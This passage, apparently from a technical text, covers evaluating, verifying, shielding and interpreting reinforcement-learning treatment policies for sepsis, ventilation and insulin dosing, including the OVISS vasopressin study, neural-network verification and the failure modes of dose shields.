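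The treated half's survival under treatment is known, so only the untreated half's is uncertain. With Γ = 2, the untreated half's odds of dying under treatment could be twice those of the treated half. This would lower the untreated half's expected survival from 80 to 67 per cent, and the policy's overall figure to 73 per cent. A simpler bound from the same paper multiplies or divides the weights by Γ, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1.

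| Γ | Policy's survival, tighter bound | Policy's survival, simpler bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 76% to 83% | 62% to 100% |
| 2 | 73% to 84% | 50% to 100% |
| 5 | 62% to 88% | 8% to 100% |

The policy's advantage over usual care becomes uncertain if hidden factors could change the odds of treatment by a factor, Γ, of about 1.6. Researchers call this value the design sensitivity, and clinicians have to judge whether hidden factors could be that strong. In intensive care, a doctor's view of the patient's skin, breathing and prospects could easily change the odds by a larger factor.

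Namkoong and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated sepsis patients with at most five decisions. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. When hidden factors changed the odds of antibiotics fivefold, the tighter method could still show that giving them was better, up to a Γ of 5.6, while the simpler bound failed at 1.75. The team thinks one confounded decision is realistic for antibiotics on arrival, before staff settle into standard protocols. It is less realistic for a vasopressor that doctors adjust at the bedside all day. The team also found that even without confounding, overlap became a problem beyond about ten decisions.

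### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Doctors may add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, when noradrenaline isn't enough, but they disagree about when to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study). The question suits off-policy evaluation because the policy decides only whether to start one drug, whereas the AI Clinician chose among 25 dose combinations.

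The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, with hourly decisions for up to 120 hours. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. At the 227 other hospitals, clinicians gave vasopressin to 31 per cent of patients, and the policy would have given it to 87 per cent. The policy would also have started the drug earlier (a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5) and at a lower noradrenaline dose (0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37).

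Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy by 31 reward points, with a 95 per cent interval from 15 to 52. In the smaller Californian test group the difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129. The paper's main text doesn't give an effective sample size, but its counts suggest little overlap between the policy's advice and the treatment patients received. The policy and the clinicians would both have given vasopressin to 2,362 patients, but they agreed on the hour for 338 of them. If all 2,362 were in the outside data, about 850 of the 10,217 patients there received exactly what the policy advised throughout, and for most of them that meant never getting vasopressin.

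The points are also hard to translate into lives. *ABC’S of AI*, a critical appraisal of the study (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the training reward deducts 20 points for a death. If that deduction applies once and survival earns nothing, the difference between everyone dying and everyone surviving is 20 points. Yet the study reports a gain of 29 points on mortality alone. The evaluation must therefore have used some other scale, which the main text doesn't explain.

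In a second analysis, which is easier to interpret, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which care matched the policy with hours in which it didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching care was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81), but the result was sensitive to the set-up.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
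| Main analysis, all outside hospitals | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Pittsburgh hospitals only, with unit and hospital features added | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not significant | |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not significant | |

The reward combines a penalty for death with small hourly amounts for changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and noradrenaline dose. Murray and colleagues point out that these amounts can add up to outweigh a death. A fall in the noradrenaline dose adds 1 point. A death at hour 60, discounted back to the first hour as in the study, subtracts about 11 points, which a dozen early hours of falling doses would cancel. Vasopressin also lets doctors reduce noradrenaline, so starting it may raise the reward even if it saves nobody. Giving each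 part equal weight doesn't fix this, because it makes death count for even less. Murray and colleagues ask for a version in which the smaller rewards can never exceed the penalty for death.

They also criticise the simple rules that the policy outperformed, such as starting vasopressin only once the noradrenaline dose exceeds 0.7. Current guidelines describe doctors starting vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose is between 0.25 and 0.5. A rule that started it at 0.25, or six hours after the onset of shock, would have been a harder test. If such a rule did as well as the policy, a hospital would have little reason to use a learned policy.

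Hidden confounding is a serious possibility here. The records lacked the source of infection and how soon surgery or drainage controlled it, and Murray and colleagues note that antibiotics were missing too. The severity of illness also affects both when patients start vasopressin and whether they survive. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes findings that patients who started vasopressin at higher noradrenaline doses or lactate levels died more often, and attributes this to the severity of sepsis, not the exact timing.

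Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. An E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole association. Where *RR* is the estimated risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1,

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Because death was common in this study, a usual approximation of the risk ratio is the square root of the odds ratio. This gives 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted, and reproduces the 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27. A hidden factor that made policy-like care 27 per cent more likely and death less likely by the same factor could therefore make the result non-significant. One such factor might be an attentive team that gives both antibiotics and vasopressin early. The paper states that the factor would have to increase both adherence to the policy and mortality,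 but such a factor would hide a benefit rather than create a false one.

As one check, the team tested whether policy-like care was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. They found no association, as they should have. But severe illness raises deaths in odd and even hours alike, so this check could not have detected confounding by severity.

The size of the estimated effect is another reason for caution. About 41 per cent of patients in the outside data died. If the odds ratio applied to the whole stay, matching the policy would mean roughly 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients, a risk ratio near 0.88. The randomised trials that Murray and colleagues cite give 0.95 for vasopressin-type drugs, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, so the estimate is close to the most favourable end of that interval. Those trials didn't test the policy's timing, which could be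 better than theirs. CHEST Physician's article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents the association as an effect in its headline. In the same article, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

### VentPilot and ventilator settings

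Researchers have evaluated ventilator policies in similar ways. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021) reported an estimated return of 83.3 for the VentAI policy, against 51.1 for physicians. VentAI changed the ventilator settings more often than clinicians did, and with each extra change, a patient's recorded treatment may stop matching what the policy would have done.

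VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published on 1 October 2026, has a result that doctors can use more easily. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes VentPilot's retrospective study of 4,296 adults. The team developed the policy on 3,002 patients and tested it on 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. After statistical weighting, patients whose care more closely matched the policy's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

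These results are associations between the care patients received and their outcomes, because no patient was assigned to treatment guided by VentPilot. As with the AI Clinician, agreement with the policy could just indicate an easier case. Nonalgorithmic makes the same point and adds that weighting can adjust only for recorded differences. The larger gain also comes from the much smaller group of patients.

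VentPilot's team separately used fitted Q evaluation, which also favoured the policy over the clinicians but measured the difference in reward points. The 5.0 days came from the other analysis, and the fitted Q result doesn't independently confirm them because both analyses use records with the same gaps. As in Rhee's stroke study, much of the apparent gain could come from differences in how ill the patients were.

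### Moving an estimate to another hospital or department

A policy's estimated gain is relative to the doctors who treated the patients in the data. In OVISS, clinicians gave vasopressin to 47 per cent of patients in the Boston data, 24 per cent in Pittsburgh and 20 per cent in a data set from 208 hospitals across the United States. The policy would have given it to 87 to 89 per cent in each data set. A hospital that already starts vasopressin early has less to gain than estimated, even if the policy is right.

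The patients may differ too. Murray and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably identify septic shock under the current definition in either the Boston or the national data. Small changes in how a team dates the onset of sepsis can change which patients enter the study and how they fare.

Moving an intensive-care policy to the emergency department is a bigger step. Both of those data sets begin when the patient reaches intensive care, so they leave out earlier treatment and patients who recovered without it. Namkoong and colleagues note that emergency patients often have no previous record at the hospital, so staff may not know about a patient's heart failure. The same pressure of 61 is then less informative than it was in the intensive-care unit where the policy's training data were recorded.

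A developer can reweight the old patients to resemble the new ones in age, blood pressure and lactate. This works only if patients who match on those factors respond to treatment the same way in both groups, and if the old data contain patients like the new ones. Reweighting cannot recover the first hour of emergency treatment if the records start later. The vasopressor adviser's statement of use names one intensive care unit, so results from elsewhere are supporting evidence at most until the developer repeats the evaluation on that unit's records.

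### A better average can hide harm

Even a perfect estimate of average survival doesn't show how many patients the policy harms, which matters for safety. In the earlier example of invented patients, survival is 76 per cent under usual care and 80 per cent under the policy. The policy could produce these same averages by saving four of every hundred patients and harming nobody, or by saving all 24 who would have died under usual care and killing 20 who would have lived.

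At most 20 patients can be harmed, because only 20 die under the policy. The two survival rates don't narrow the range of 0 to 20 any further. A randomised trial alone couldn't either, because each patient receives only one of the two treatments and nobody sees what the other would have done.

Doctors may be able to identify some of the patients whom the policy harms. Suppose 10 of the 100 have heart failure, and the policy lowers their survival from 70 to 50 per cent. Among the other 90, it raises survival from 77 to 83 per cent. Average survival still rises from 76 to 80 per cent. With enough data, separate estimates for the two groups would reveal the harm, and the developer could exclude patients with heart failure from the intended use. But an overall effective sample size of 103 would include only about ten patients with heart failure, too few to distinguish 70 per cent survival from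 50 per cent.

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared groups by sex, race and age and found no significant differences. Those comparisons are important for fairness, but the groups most at risk from a particular drug are often defined by medical characteristics. The developer needs clinicians to name those groups before anyone looks at the results, because a search through dozens of groups will find apparent harm by chance.

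### What an estimate can justify

An estimate from old records is most useful for deciding whether a trial is worthwhile and ethical. For the vasopressor adviser, a reasonable case for a trial would need an effective sample size in the hundreds, importance weights that average close to 1, and a gain that appears under both importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation, and across reasonable choices of reward and step length. The gain should also remain after allowing for as much hidden confounding as the unit's own doctors think plausible, and it should be no larger than is believable given earlier trials. The adviser should suggest only doses that some doctors already give, so that patients in the trial receive no treatment outside normal practice.

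A good policy can fail these tests, because confounding by severity can also hide a benefit. But stopping a good policy at this stage gives up a possible improvement, whereas accepting a bad one puts patients at risk, so it makes sense to require less evidence for stopping. If even the upper bound falls below usual care, the developer should drop the policy. If almost no patients received the policy's doses, the records can't justify a trial, and the developer can either restrict the policy to more common doses or look for other evidence.

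OVISS makes a fair case for testing earlier vasopressin, but not for using its policy at the bedside, and its own team calls for randomised trials first. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial of a related question, which randomly assigns whole hospitals to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute. Both thresholds fall within current practice. If the lower threshold saves more lives, that would support starting vasopressin earlier, as the OVISS policy generally does, but would also give hospitals a simple rule they could use without that policy. If it saves no more, the estimated benefit of earlier treatment would be harder to believe.

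The estimate also affects the size of the trial. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in survival from 76 to 80 per cent, a trial needs about 1,700 patients in each group. If confounding doubled the apparent gain, and survival really rises only to 78 per cent, it needs about 6,900. A developer who relies on the inflated estimate could run a trial too small to detect the real benefit, and would be even less likely to detect a rare harm.

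## Verifying properties and blocking unsafe actions

The third claim in the vasopressor adviser's safety argument is that the policy meets its requirements. An estimate of average survival can't support this claim, because a breach that affects one patient in a thousand barely changes the average. Tests on past patients help, but they cover only the cases in the test data. Verification covers every case in a mathematical model or in a range of inputs. Where verification fails or is impractical, a shield can check each dose before it takes effect.

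### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process offers a choice of actions in each state. Once a policy makes that choice, only chance is left, and the process becomes a *Markov chain* with the transition probabilities

$$T_\pi(s'\mid s)=T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a four-state example small enough to solve by hand. From the starting state, action A leads to recovery with probability 0.3 and to a second state, say organ failure, with probability 0.7. Action B leads to organ failure with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. Patients with organ failure recover with probability 0.8 and die with probability 0.2.

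Write *x*(*s*) for the probability that a patient in state *s* eventually recovers. It is 1 in the recovery state and 0 in the death state. In every other state it is the average over the possible next states:

$$x(s)=\sum_{s'}T_\pi(s'\mid s)\,x(s')$$

For organ failure this gives 0.8. A policy that chooses A at the start therefore has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and one that chooses B has 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. In a larger chain, where patients can return to earlier states, a program called a probabilistic model checker solves all the equations together, without simulating any patients.

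A model checker can also find the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. Gross used one on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark and found that survival lies between 63.3 and 87.5 per cent whatever the policy. The benchmark is simplified, but it comes from the same hospital records as the AI Clinician, so its upper limit is one more reason to doubt the estimate that implied 99.75 per cent survival under the AI Clinician's policy.

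### Requirements in temporal logic

A model checker needs each requirement in a formal notation. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* has symbols for what happens over the course of treatment. ◇φ means that φ becomes true at some point, and φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₁ stays true until φ₂ becomes true. Two requirements for the example might be:

- At least 80 per cent of patients recover: P≥0.8(◇ recovery).
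- At most half of patients develop organ failure: P≤0.5(◇ organ failure).

A policy that chooses A meets the first requirement, with a probability of 0.86, but fails the second because 70 per cent of patients develop organ failure. A policy that chooses B fails the first requirement but meets the second, because only 40 per cent of patients develop organ failure and the other 60 per cent die before they can. The calculation is correct, but the second requirement is flawed. A better version would require at least a quarter of patients to recover without ever developing organ failure, or P≥0.25(¬organ failure U recovery), where ¬ means "not". The probability of this is 0.3 under A and 0 under B.

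The next state of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, so a requirement about a patient's history needs extra states. To check that no patient spends four consecutive reviews with a pressure below 65, the developer can add a counter that runs from 0 to 4. This can make the model up to five times as large.

The answers are exact only for the model. Suppose the 0.8 was estimated from 25 patients with organ failure, of whom 20 recovered. The 95 per cent interval for that probability runs from about 0.61 to 0.91, so survival under A could be from 0.73 to 0.94, and the policy might fail the first requirement.

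### Checking a neural network over a range of inputs

The AI Clinician's policy is a table with 750 states, so a reviewer can check a rule about doses by reading every row. Many newer policies are neural networks with continuous inputs, which have too many input combinations to check one by one. Neural-network verification instead proves a property for a whole range of inputs at once.

An invented network reads only the mean arterial pressure *p* and suggests a noradrenaline rate in micrograms per kilogram per minute:

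$$h_1=\max(0,\,70-p),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,62-p),\qquad \text{rate}=0.02\,h_1-0.015\,h_2$$

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. The first requirement is that the rate is above zero for every pressure from 50 to 60. Over that range, *h*₁ lies between 10 and 20, and *h*₂ between 2 and 12. The rate is therefore at least 0.02 × 10 − 0.015 × 12 = 0.02 and at most 0.02 × 20 − 0.015 × 2 = 0.37. The lower bound is above zero, so the requirement holds for every pressure in the range, including any that don't appear in the patient records.

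Now suppose the rate must also stay below 0.30. The upper bound of 0.37 doesn't prove this, although the highest rate the network gives in this range is 0.22. The bound is too high because it combines the *h*₁ of a patient at 50 with the *h*₂ of a patient at 60. Splitting the range lowers the upper bound to 0.295 for pressures from 50 to 55 and 0.27 for pressures from 55 to 60, so the requirement holds in both halves.

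Splitting the inputs quickly multiplies the work. Cutting each of 47 inputs in half would create about 140 trillion combinations. Exact methods split the ReLUs instead. A ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, and fixing which of the two it does makes that part of the network linear and easy to check. Each split creates two new problems, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains, so 20 undecided ReLUs can produce about a million cases.

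*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that avoids most of this work. In the version in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the program starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU only after repairing it too many times. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems need no splits at all. The original method proved properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

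Verification tools have improved since 2017. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit of 68 million nodes for Marabou, a current verifier. The number of nodes is only a rough guide, because the difficulty of verification also depends on the property and the width of the input range. A developer shouldn't assume that a tool can verify a particular policy until somebody has tried it.

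### Proofs that include the patient

The interval calculation is a proof about the policy alone. It shows which rates the network outputs at certain pressures, but not whether those rates raise a patient's blood pressure. A proof about the policy and patient together needs a mathematical model of the patient, and its conclusions apply to real patients only as far as that model is accurate.

Sirman and colleagues combined both kinds of proof for a small network that chooses a dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic, every 12 hours. Too much of the drug damages the kidneys, so they wanted to prove that its concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit. They first used Marabou to check whether the current concentration plus the peak added by the new dose stays within the limit. The check covered every combination of inputs within set ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to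 100 kg.

They then extended this to any number of doses with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose the limit is 20 mg per litre and the concentration is 14 when the next dose is due. The new dose may add at most 6 at its peak. Each dose peaks before the next one is due, so by then the total is falling and still within the limit. The same argument applies to every later dose.

This second proof assumes that the body behaves like one well-mixed container, that the concentration reading is correct, and that the patient's absorption and elimination rates are known. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin through a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The formula for the total includes only the controller's doses, so after the first dose it leaves out any drug that was in the blood before treatment.

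The property covers only overdose, so a network that gave almost no vancomycin would satisfy it even if the patient died of the infection. Sirman and colleagues built their network to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate how well it treats infections.

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, proved that an insulin controller keeps glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L in a patient model. The model's three variables are glucose, insulin in the blood, and insulin's delayed effect on glucose. The proof assumes known ranges for the patient's characteristics and upper limits on the effect of meals and on estimation errors. In 300 simulations with this model, glucose never left the range.

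The team then connected the same controller to a more detailed simulator with 13 quantities. With three meals a day, all six virtual patients went above the range, for 6.6 per cent of the time on average, but none fell below it. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to the simpler model. That model leaves out, for example, the time insulin takes to reach the blood from under the skin.

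A proof about software needs fewer assumptions about the body. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) translated the most critical parts of their insulin-delivery program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They found nine bugs. The core dosing algorithms were correct, but less prominent parts, such as the user settings, interacted with them in unexpected ways. A hospital could ask for the same kind of check on the software around any treatment policy.

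None of these three controllers came from reinforcement learning. Sirman and colleagues suggest extending their method to policies learned from past records and to vasopressors. Vasopressors would be harder, because there is no equally simple and trusted formula for how a patient with sepsis responds to noradrenaline.

### Shields and hard dose limits

A shield doesn't require the developer to understand or verify the whole policy. For the vasopressor adviser, it could work as follows:

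1. Check the age of the latest pressure reading. If it is more than 15 minutes old, show no rate.
2. Work out the permitted rates. They lie between 0 and 0.5 and within 0.15 of the current rate, and they exclude zero if the pressure is below 60 and the patient is on no vasopressor.
3. If the policy's suggestion is permitted, show it unchanged.
4. Otherwise, show the nearest permitted rate and tell the doctor about the change.
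5. If no rate is permitted, show none and explain why.

If the current rate is 0.10 and the policy suggests 0.40, the doctor sees 0.25. These few rules are much easier to test than the network that produced the 0.40.

The simplest shields are fixed dose limits. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes two for a language model that proposes insulin doses. One caps the insulin still active in the body. The other blocks extra doses when, for example, glucose is below 5.6 mmol/L and falling by more than 0.11 mmol/L per minute. The paper claims that these limits make the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations". That claim is too strong, because both limits rely on measurements or estimates that may be wrong.

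Venugopalan and colleagues limit insulin delivery according to the patient's changing needs. A simple controller calculates insulin from current readings, while a neural network is designed to anticipate meals. The insulin delivered by the network can exceed what the simple controller would give by no more than three hours' worth of background insulin. To test this limit, the team multiplied the network's doses by ten in 21 virtual patients. Time in the target glucose range fell from 88 per cent with correct doses to zero without the limit, but only to 78 per cent with it. When the network worked properly, the limit reduced time in range by less than two percentage points. Only one person has used the full system for insulin delivery, so most of the evidence comes from simulation.

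A *predictive shield* forecasts the effect of each candidate dose. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on simulated patients with diabetes. Their shield penalises doses predicted to take glucose below 4.4 mmol/L, which leaves a margin of 0.5 above the clinical limit of 3.9. If predictions are too high by more than this margin at most 1 per cent of the time, a permitted dose should keep glucose above 3.9 at least 99 per cent of the time. But if errors are independent, a 1 per cent failure rate would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure over 30 decisions.

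This shield also leaves gaps. It makes risky doses less likely but does not rule them out. It switches off when glucose is between 3.3 and 4.4 mmol/L, because small errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. A patient whose glucose is already too low, at 3.6, therefore gets whatever dose the policy recommends.

Kwon and colleagues report that the shield increased time in range by an average of 6 percentage points in type 1 diabetes. Their results give that average only if one excludes the two algorithms that did slightly worse with the shield. The average across all eight algorithms is 4.5 percentage points.

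### Shields compared with reward penalties

A shield can override the policy's chosen dose before it reaches the patient, whereas a penalty only changes which doses the policy prefers. Festor and colleagues' penalty left most of the AI Clinician's hazardous choices in place. A shield based on the same four scenarios would have blocked them all, because it could use each patient's actual blood pressure instead of the policy's clusters. But it would also have recommended treatment for dying patients whose doctors had deliberately withheld it.

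Limits that apply only during training may also fail on new patients. Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms to respect safety constraints, each on a single virtual patient of a given type, and tested them on other virtual patients. Seven lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range, and the eighth had performed badly from the start.

Penalties have an advantage when harm takes time to appear. An algorithm can learn to avoid a dose that causes harm eight hours later, which a check on the current dose may miss. A developer can use both, but a shield changes the policy, so the shielded policy needs its own evaluation. If the shield replaced one dose in ten at random, about 85 per cent of patients with 18 decisions would have at least one dose changed, and an estimate of the original policy's value would not describe their treatment.

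### How a shield can fail

A shield can act on a wrong reading. The sensor for an arterial line must be level with the heart. If a nurse raises the bed by 20 cm without moving the sensor, the reading rises by about 15 mmHg. A true pressure of 50 then appears as 65, and the shield allows a vasopressor rate of zero. The developer can allow for small errors. If readings are never more than 5 too high, requiring treatment at every reading below 65 protects everyone whose true pressure is below 60. Protecting the same patients against an error of 15 would mean treating everyone with a reading below 75, including many who need no vasopressor.

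Venugopalan and colleagues compare the patient's response with what their program predicts. If glucose falls at least 1.7 mmol/L per hour faster than predicted, the program stops insulin. Over 90 days, their one full user triggered this check about 9 per cent of the time. In a week the team reviewed with him, exercise had caused all the episodes of 30 minutes or longer. Such a check can detect that the program's model of the patient is wrong, but it still needs a working sensor.

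Doses that are safe one at a time can also be harmful together. Suppose a man's glucose is 14 mmol/L, his target is 6, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 2. He needs 4 units, and the shield allows up to 4 units per dose. At noon the policy gives him 4. Insulin acts slowly, so his glucose is still high at 13:00 and 14:00, and the policy gives 4 more each time. If each dose wears off evenly over six hours, he has about 10 active units after the third, enough to kill him. A cap of 5 active units would have cut the 13:00 dose to about 1.7. A vasopressor shield that limits each change to 0.15 has a similar weakness, because it allows the rate to rise from 0.05 to 0.50 in three reviews while an undetected bleed gets worse.

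The fallback may be dangerous too. Suppose doctors raise the noradrenaline to 0.70 in an emergency. The limit on changes now permits rates from 0.55 to 0.85, but the maximum is 0.50, so no rate meets both requirements. The adviser can withhold its recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor, but a pump must either keep infusing at some rate or stop. If it stops, the drug wears off within minutes and the patient's blood pressure may collapse.

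Stopping insulin is often safer, but Venugopalan and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin is still active. *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System* (2024) describes a controller that stops insulin when glucose falls below 4.4 mmol/L. Restarting also needs care, because active insulin keeps falling during the pause and the patient is in a different state by then.

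Kwon and colleagues found that a shield with fixed rules often made control worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again. Lowering the maximum dose might help, but *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) points out that such a change may introduce new faults. For a noradrenaline pump, holding the last rate is usually safer than stopping, unless that rate was the error. The developer therefore has to test the fallback, like any other treatment, from every state in which the shield could trigger it.

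## Finding out what drives the policy's decisions

Verification and shields deal with written requirements, and a policy can meet them all for a bad reason. A vasopressor adviser that mostly repeated the current rate would never break the limit on dose changes. It would also agree with doctors most of the time, since they often leave an infusion alone, but it would be useless to a patient who was getting worse. *Introspection* means examining a trained policy to learn what it does, which inputs it relies on and what it represents internally. Its main use in a safety case is to find hazards that nobody has listed. An explanation of a decision is *faithful* if it describes what actually drives the policy, and many explanations look convincing without being faithful.

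### Maps of doses and of disagreement

The easiest method is to compare how often the policy and clinicians choose each dose. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* presents these counts for sepsis as maps, each a grid of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Clinicians gave neither treatment about 25 per cent of the time and avoided vasopressors about 85 per cent of the time. All the learned policies withheld treatment less often than the clinicians did. A reviewer can see from such a map within minutes that a policy treats more patients than doctors do, and can ask why.

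Two maps can look the same even if the policy and the doctors treat different patients. A reviewer therefore also needs to compare the doses patient by patient. One summary is the rate of agreement. In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, a study of 3,051 intensive-care admissions with sepsis, agreement between the policy and the doctors rose during training from 22 to 63 per cent, with five actions to choose from. How good 63 per cent is depends on how often the two would agree by chance, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

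$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If doctors and the policy both choose the most common action 60 per cent of the time and each of the other four 10 per cent of the time, they would agree 40 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa would then be 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. A policy that always recommended the most common action would agree with these doctors 60 per cent of the time but have a kappa of zero.

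A policy that always agreed with doctors would add nothing, so high agreement isn't the goal. A disagreement map is useful because it shows where the differences cluster. In the sepsis policies of Nanayakkara and colleagues, they clustered among patients close to death, for whom the policies recommended vasopressors and doctors often did not. To test whether this was an artifact of training, the team changed how the training sampled past experience, tried another algorithm, and combined several networks in two ways, one of them a vote. The pattern persisted each time, which makes a training artifact unlikely. But all the versions learned from the same records, which omitted families' decisions to stop treatment, and more retraining could not have revealed that omission. A better next step is for doctors to read the charts of the patients with the largest disagreements, without knowing which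 dose came from the policy.

### Removing or shuffling an input

A reviewer can find out whether an input matters by removing it and seeing what changes. In a neural network, this means setting every connection from that input to zero, which engineers call *pruning*. Alternatively, the reviewer can use *permutation*, which means shuffling the input's values among the patients, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much the recommended doses change.

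Both methods can miss inputs that overlap. For example, a hypothetical policy recommends 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute if blood pressure is low, and adds 0.20 if lactate is high *or* the blood is too acidic. A patient with all three problems gets 0.30. Replacing her blood pressure with a normal value lowers the dose to 0.20. Replacing only her lactate or only her acidity doesn't change the dose, because the other still triggers the extra 0.20. Both inputs look irrelevant, although together they account for two thirds of the dose. Sepsis records contain many such overlaps, so a reviewer should also remove related inputs as a group.

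The methods can also create patients who could not exist. Pruning an input has the same effect as setting it to zero. If the network receives blood pressure in mmHg, pruning that input tests the network on a patient with no blood pressure, but if the developer has rescaled the inputs so that zero means average, it tests the network on a patient with average pressure. Shuffling uses real values but may give a patient two litres of fluid in the last four hours and only one since admission. The training data contained no such patients, and the network's doses for them may have little to do with its doses for real ones.

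### The COOL-MC sepsis study

Gross used the program COOL-MC to combine both methods with model checking in the February 2026 study of the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. The benchmark has 717 states, one of them an artificial starting point. For each state, the policy receives 47 measurements, averaged over the patients in that state's cluster.

The model checker first calculated limits that apply to every policy. Besides the survival limits of 0.633 and 0.8751, it showed that, whatever the treatment, at least 44 per cent of patients enter the worst quarter of states for organ failure and at least 5 per cent die without ever entering it. These limits help a reviewer avoid blaming a policy for deterioration that is inevitable in the model.

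Gross then trained a neural network that gave simulated patients a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible. The network began by copying the best action in every state, which the model checker had already worked out. It then practised for 25,000 simulated courses of treatment, during which a shield replaced every inferior action with one of the best. The score shows that the network learned the answers it received. It provides very little evidence about real patients, because those answers are optimal only in the benchmark, whose creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

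Counting patients is more informative than counting states. The policy recommends maximum fluid without a vasopressor in 20.4 per cent of states, but 54 per cent of patients reach such a state at some point. It recommends the maximum of both treatments in only 2.8 per cent of states, yet about 10 per cent of patients receive that combination, so a dose map that counted states would make the most aggressive treatment look rarer than it is. About 22 per cent of patients survive without the policy ever treating them.

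Gross pruned each of the 47 inputs in turn and recalculated survival. Pruning the fluid dose from the previous four hours caused the largest fall in survival. The same input ranked first by permutation in 93.4 per cent of states, and every patient passes through at least one of those states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organs. Such a policy could work in the benchmark, where past doses and the patient's condition are related in a fixed way, but fail in a hospital where they aren't.

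The survival score didn't reveal this dependence, which is a good argument for introspection. But the ranking doesn't establish that the policy has the habit Gross describes. The network only had to distinguish 717 fixed states, and the previous fluid dose may have been the easiest way to do so. Units can also inflate an input's importance. If a network receives fluid in millilitres, with values in the hundreds or thousands, and lactate in single digits, removing fluid may change its output more than removing lactate simply because the fluid values are larger.

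An input's importance also doesn't show whether raising it would raise or lower the recommended dose. Some reliance on past fluid is desirable, as Lu and colleagues argued. A sensible policy might give less fluid after a large dose, while a policy with the suspected habit would give more, and the previous dose could rank as the most important input for both. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to raise the previous dose, hold the other 46 inputs fixed, and see whether the recommended dose rises or falls.

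### Shapley values

Many medical papers report Shapley values, often computed with a method called SHAP. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the policy's output. For input *i*,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all *n* inputs, *C* is any group of those inputs that excludes *i*, and *v*(*C*) is the output when the policy is given only the inputs in *C*. The formula gives the average change in output when *i* is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time.

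For the invented policy, the calculation starts from a patient with three normal readings and a dose of zero. Lactate adds 0.20 to the dose if it comes before acidity and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so lactate's share is 0.10. Acidity and pressure also get 0.10 each. The shares add up to the full 0.30, and the two overlapping inputs no longer get a share of zero.

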